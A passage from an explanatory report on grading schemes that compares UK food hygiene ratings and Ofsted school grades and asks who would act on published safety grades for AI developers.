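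Local officers thought inspectors applied the Scottish scheme uniformly, while officers in England and Wales noticed differences in how councils scored businesses. Simple error would also produce more such differences on a scale with more grades.

Owners in all four countries generally doubted that their customers used the results. The most common reason they gave for wanting a good result was pride. Vegeris found better hygiene but little sign of the customer pressure that was supposed to produce it. Grades may change a company's behaviour even when few outsiders read them, as long as the people who run it care how they look.

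#### How diners use the scale now

In the Food Standards Agency's *Food and You 2* (2026), 55% of adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland said they had checked a food hygiene rating in the past year, up from between 41% and 44% in earlier surveys. In Scotland, where the pass scheme has only two results, over two fifths told Food Standards Scotland in July 2026 that they had used it in the last few months. The questions cover different periods, so the figures can't show which scheme people use more. More Scots judge hygiene by the general appearance of the premises (59%) than by the certificate (40%).

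Whether people see the result also matters. Wales has required businesses to display their rating since 2013. In an earlier Food Standards Agency survey, 58% of people in Wales had checked a rating in the past year, compared with 42% across the three countries. Display is still voluntary in England, where almost three-quarters of businesses now show their rating, according to Food Safety News' *Upward trend of hygiene rating display continues in England* (2025).

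The best evidence for the scale is that many diners want a higher rating than 3, which means "generally satisfactory" and which officials treat as broadly compliant with the law. When the agency asked people who knew the scheme for the lowest rating they would usually accept, 52% chose 4, up from 39% in 2020–21. According to a summary by IFST, a professional body for food scientists, an earlier report by the agency's chief scientific adviser found that 95% of businesses had a 3 or above and 67% had a 5. A pass mark of 3 would have put nearly all of them in one group, so diners who wanted at least a 4 could not have told which businesses had only a 3.

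Many diners therefore treat the scale as pass-fail, with a higher pass mark than the regulator's. Vegeris reports, however, that consumers disagreed about what standard of hygiene each number stood for. Food Standards Scotland has asked consumers whether more tiers would influence where they eat, according to Community Food and Health, but it has kept its two-result scheme.

### Why England dropped one-word school grades

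Many people acted on the grades given to English schools. Until September 2024 the schools inspectorate, Ofsted, gave each state school an overall grade of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. Parents used the grade to choose schools, and estate agents used it to sell houses. A council-run school graded inadequate normally had to transfer to an academy trust, an independent body that runs state schools. The boundary between "requires improvement" and "inadequate" therefore worked as a pass-fail threshold.

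In November 2022 Ofsted inspected Caversham Primary School in Reading. It rated the school good in every area except leadership, which it rated inadequate because of problems with safeguarding, the protection of children from harm. Under Ofsted's rules, that made the school's overall grade inadequate. The head teacher, Ruth Perry, killed herself in January 2023, before the report came out, and a coroner later found that the inspection had contributed to her death. Inspectors returned in June 2023 and rated the school good.

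The aggregation rule had a rationale, since good teaching doesn't make up for a failure to protect children. But parents couldn't learn from the single word what the school's strengths were, or how quickly it could fix the problem. Ofsted has since introduced a pause for schools whose only serious fault is in safeguarding. If a school can fix the fault within three months, inspectors return and complete the inspection then.

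The government abolished Ofsted's overall grade for schools in September 2024, arguing that it gave parents little information while the stakes for schools were high. In an Ofsted consultation that year, only about four in ten parents and three in ten education professionals supported one-word judgements. Defenders of the grades had argued that parents valued their simplicity.

Ofsted replaced its old school inspection reports with report cards in November 2025. Inspectors grade areas such as achievement, inclusion, and attendance and behaviour on five levels, from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional", and record safeguarding separately as met or not met. In a YouGov survey for Ofsted, almost seven in ten parents preferred the new cards and 15% preferred the old reports. The survey result does not show whether the cards help parents choose a better school.

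Teaching unions objected that the cards kept the pressure of grading and spread it over more judgements. A review of staff wellbeing that Ofsted commissioned also warned that the new system did not reduce the pressure on school leaders to get a good result. One head teachers' union went to court to stop the new inspections and failed. The reform removed the official overall opinion, but a newspaper can still add up the grades and publish its own league table.

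Readers can also learn to discount grades. Ho and colleagues cite an American study in which school grades affected house prices at first, but less over time because the grades fluctuated so much by chance. If an AI developer's grade rose and fell every year while its safeguards stayed the same, buyers would have good reason to ignore it too.

### Who would use a grade for an AI developer

There is little public evidence that readers of AI audits have acted on a grade, though some uses may have gone unnoticed because contracts and insurance policies are usually confidential. Few of these readers can respond as easily as a diner, who can act on a hygiene rating by going to another restaurant.

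Regulators could use grades to decide which developers to inspect first, much as the US nuclear regulator uses its colour ratings. The Belfer Center study found that governments have rarely acted even on plain findings about AI models. No regulator is known to have acted against a developer because of a poor grade in the AI Safety Index. Illinois's compulsory audits don't begin until 2028, so nobody can yet say how its attorney general will use them.

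Businesses that buy AI ask for audit results, mostly pass-fail ones. Microsoft has asked some of its suppliers of AI systems for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and Anthropic advertises that it holds the certificate. A purchasing department can check a certificate in minutes and make it a condition of the contract. It could do the same with a minimum grade, but that would turn the grade into a pass-fail test, as the US Defense Department does with its 110-point security score. No contract is publicly known to require a minimum safety grade from an AI developer, and no published study appears to show that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate changes which supplier wins.

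Insurers have a stronger reason to want detail, because they can charge a riskier client more instead of turning it away. A few already assess AI systems before they insure them. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI that underperforms, after its own technical review. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines an audit standard for AI agents with insurance. These insurers examine particular products rather than a developer's overall safety. Other insurers have moved towards excluding AI-related claims, which requires no grade. No insurer is publicly known to set premiums by the published safety grades of AI companies.

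Investors could treat a low grade as a warning of lawsuits, fines or a delayed product. When they read company accounts, though, many mainly check that the auditor's opinion is clean. xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026, weeks after it received a D in the AI Safety Index. The grade did not prevent the investment, though xAI might have raised the money on better terms with a B. There is no published evidence that a safety grade has changed an AI company's share price or funding terms.

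The public is less likely than buyers or regulators to see a grade. Restaurants display their ratings by the door, but AI companies' safety grades appear in reports on other organisations' websites, and no major chatbot shows users its maker's grade. No known study has tested whether people would switch chatbots if they were shown these grades. Legislators could require companies to display a grade on the sign-up page, as Wales requires restaurants to do at the door, but switching to a safer chatbot would do little to protect people from others' misuse of the one they left.
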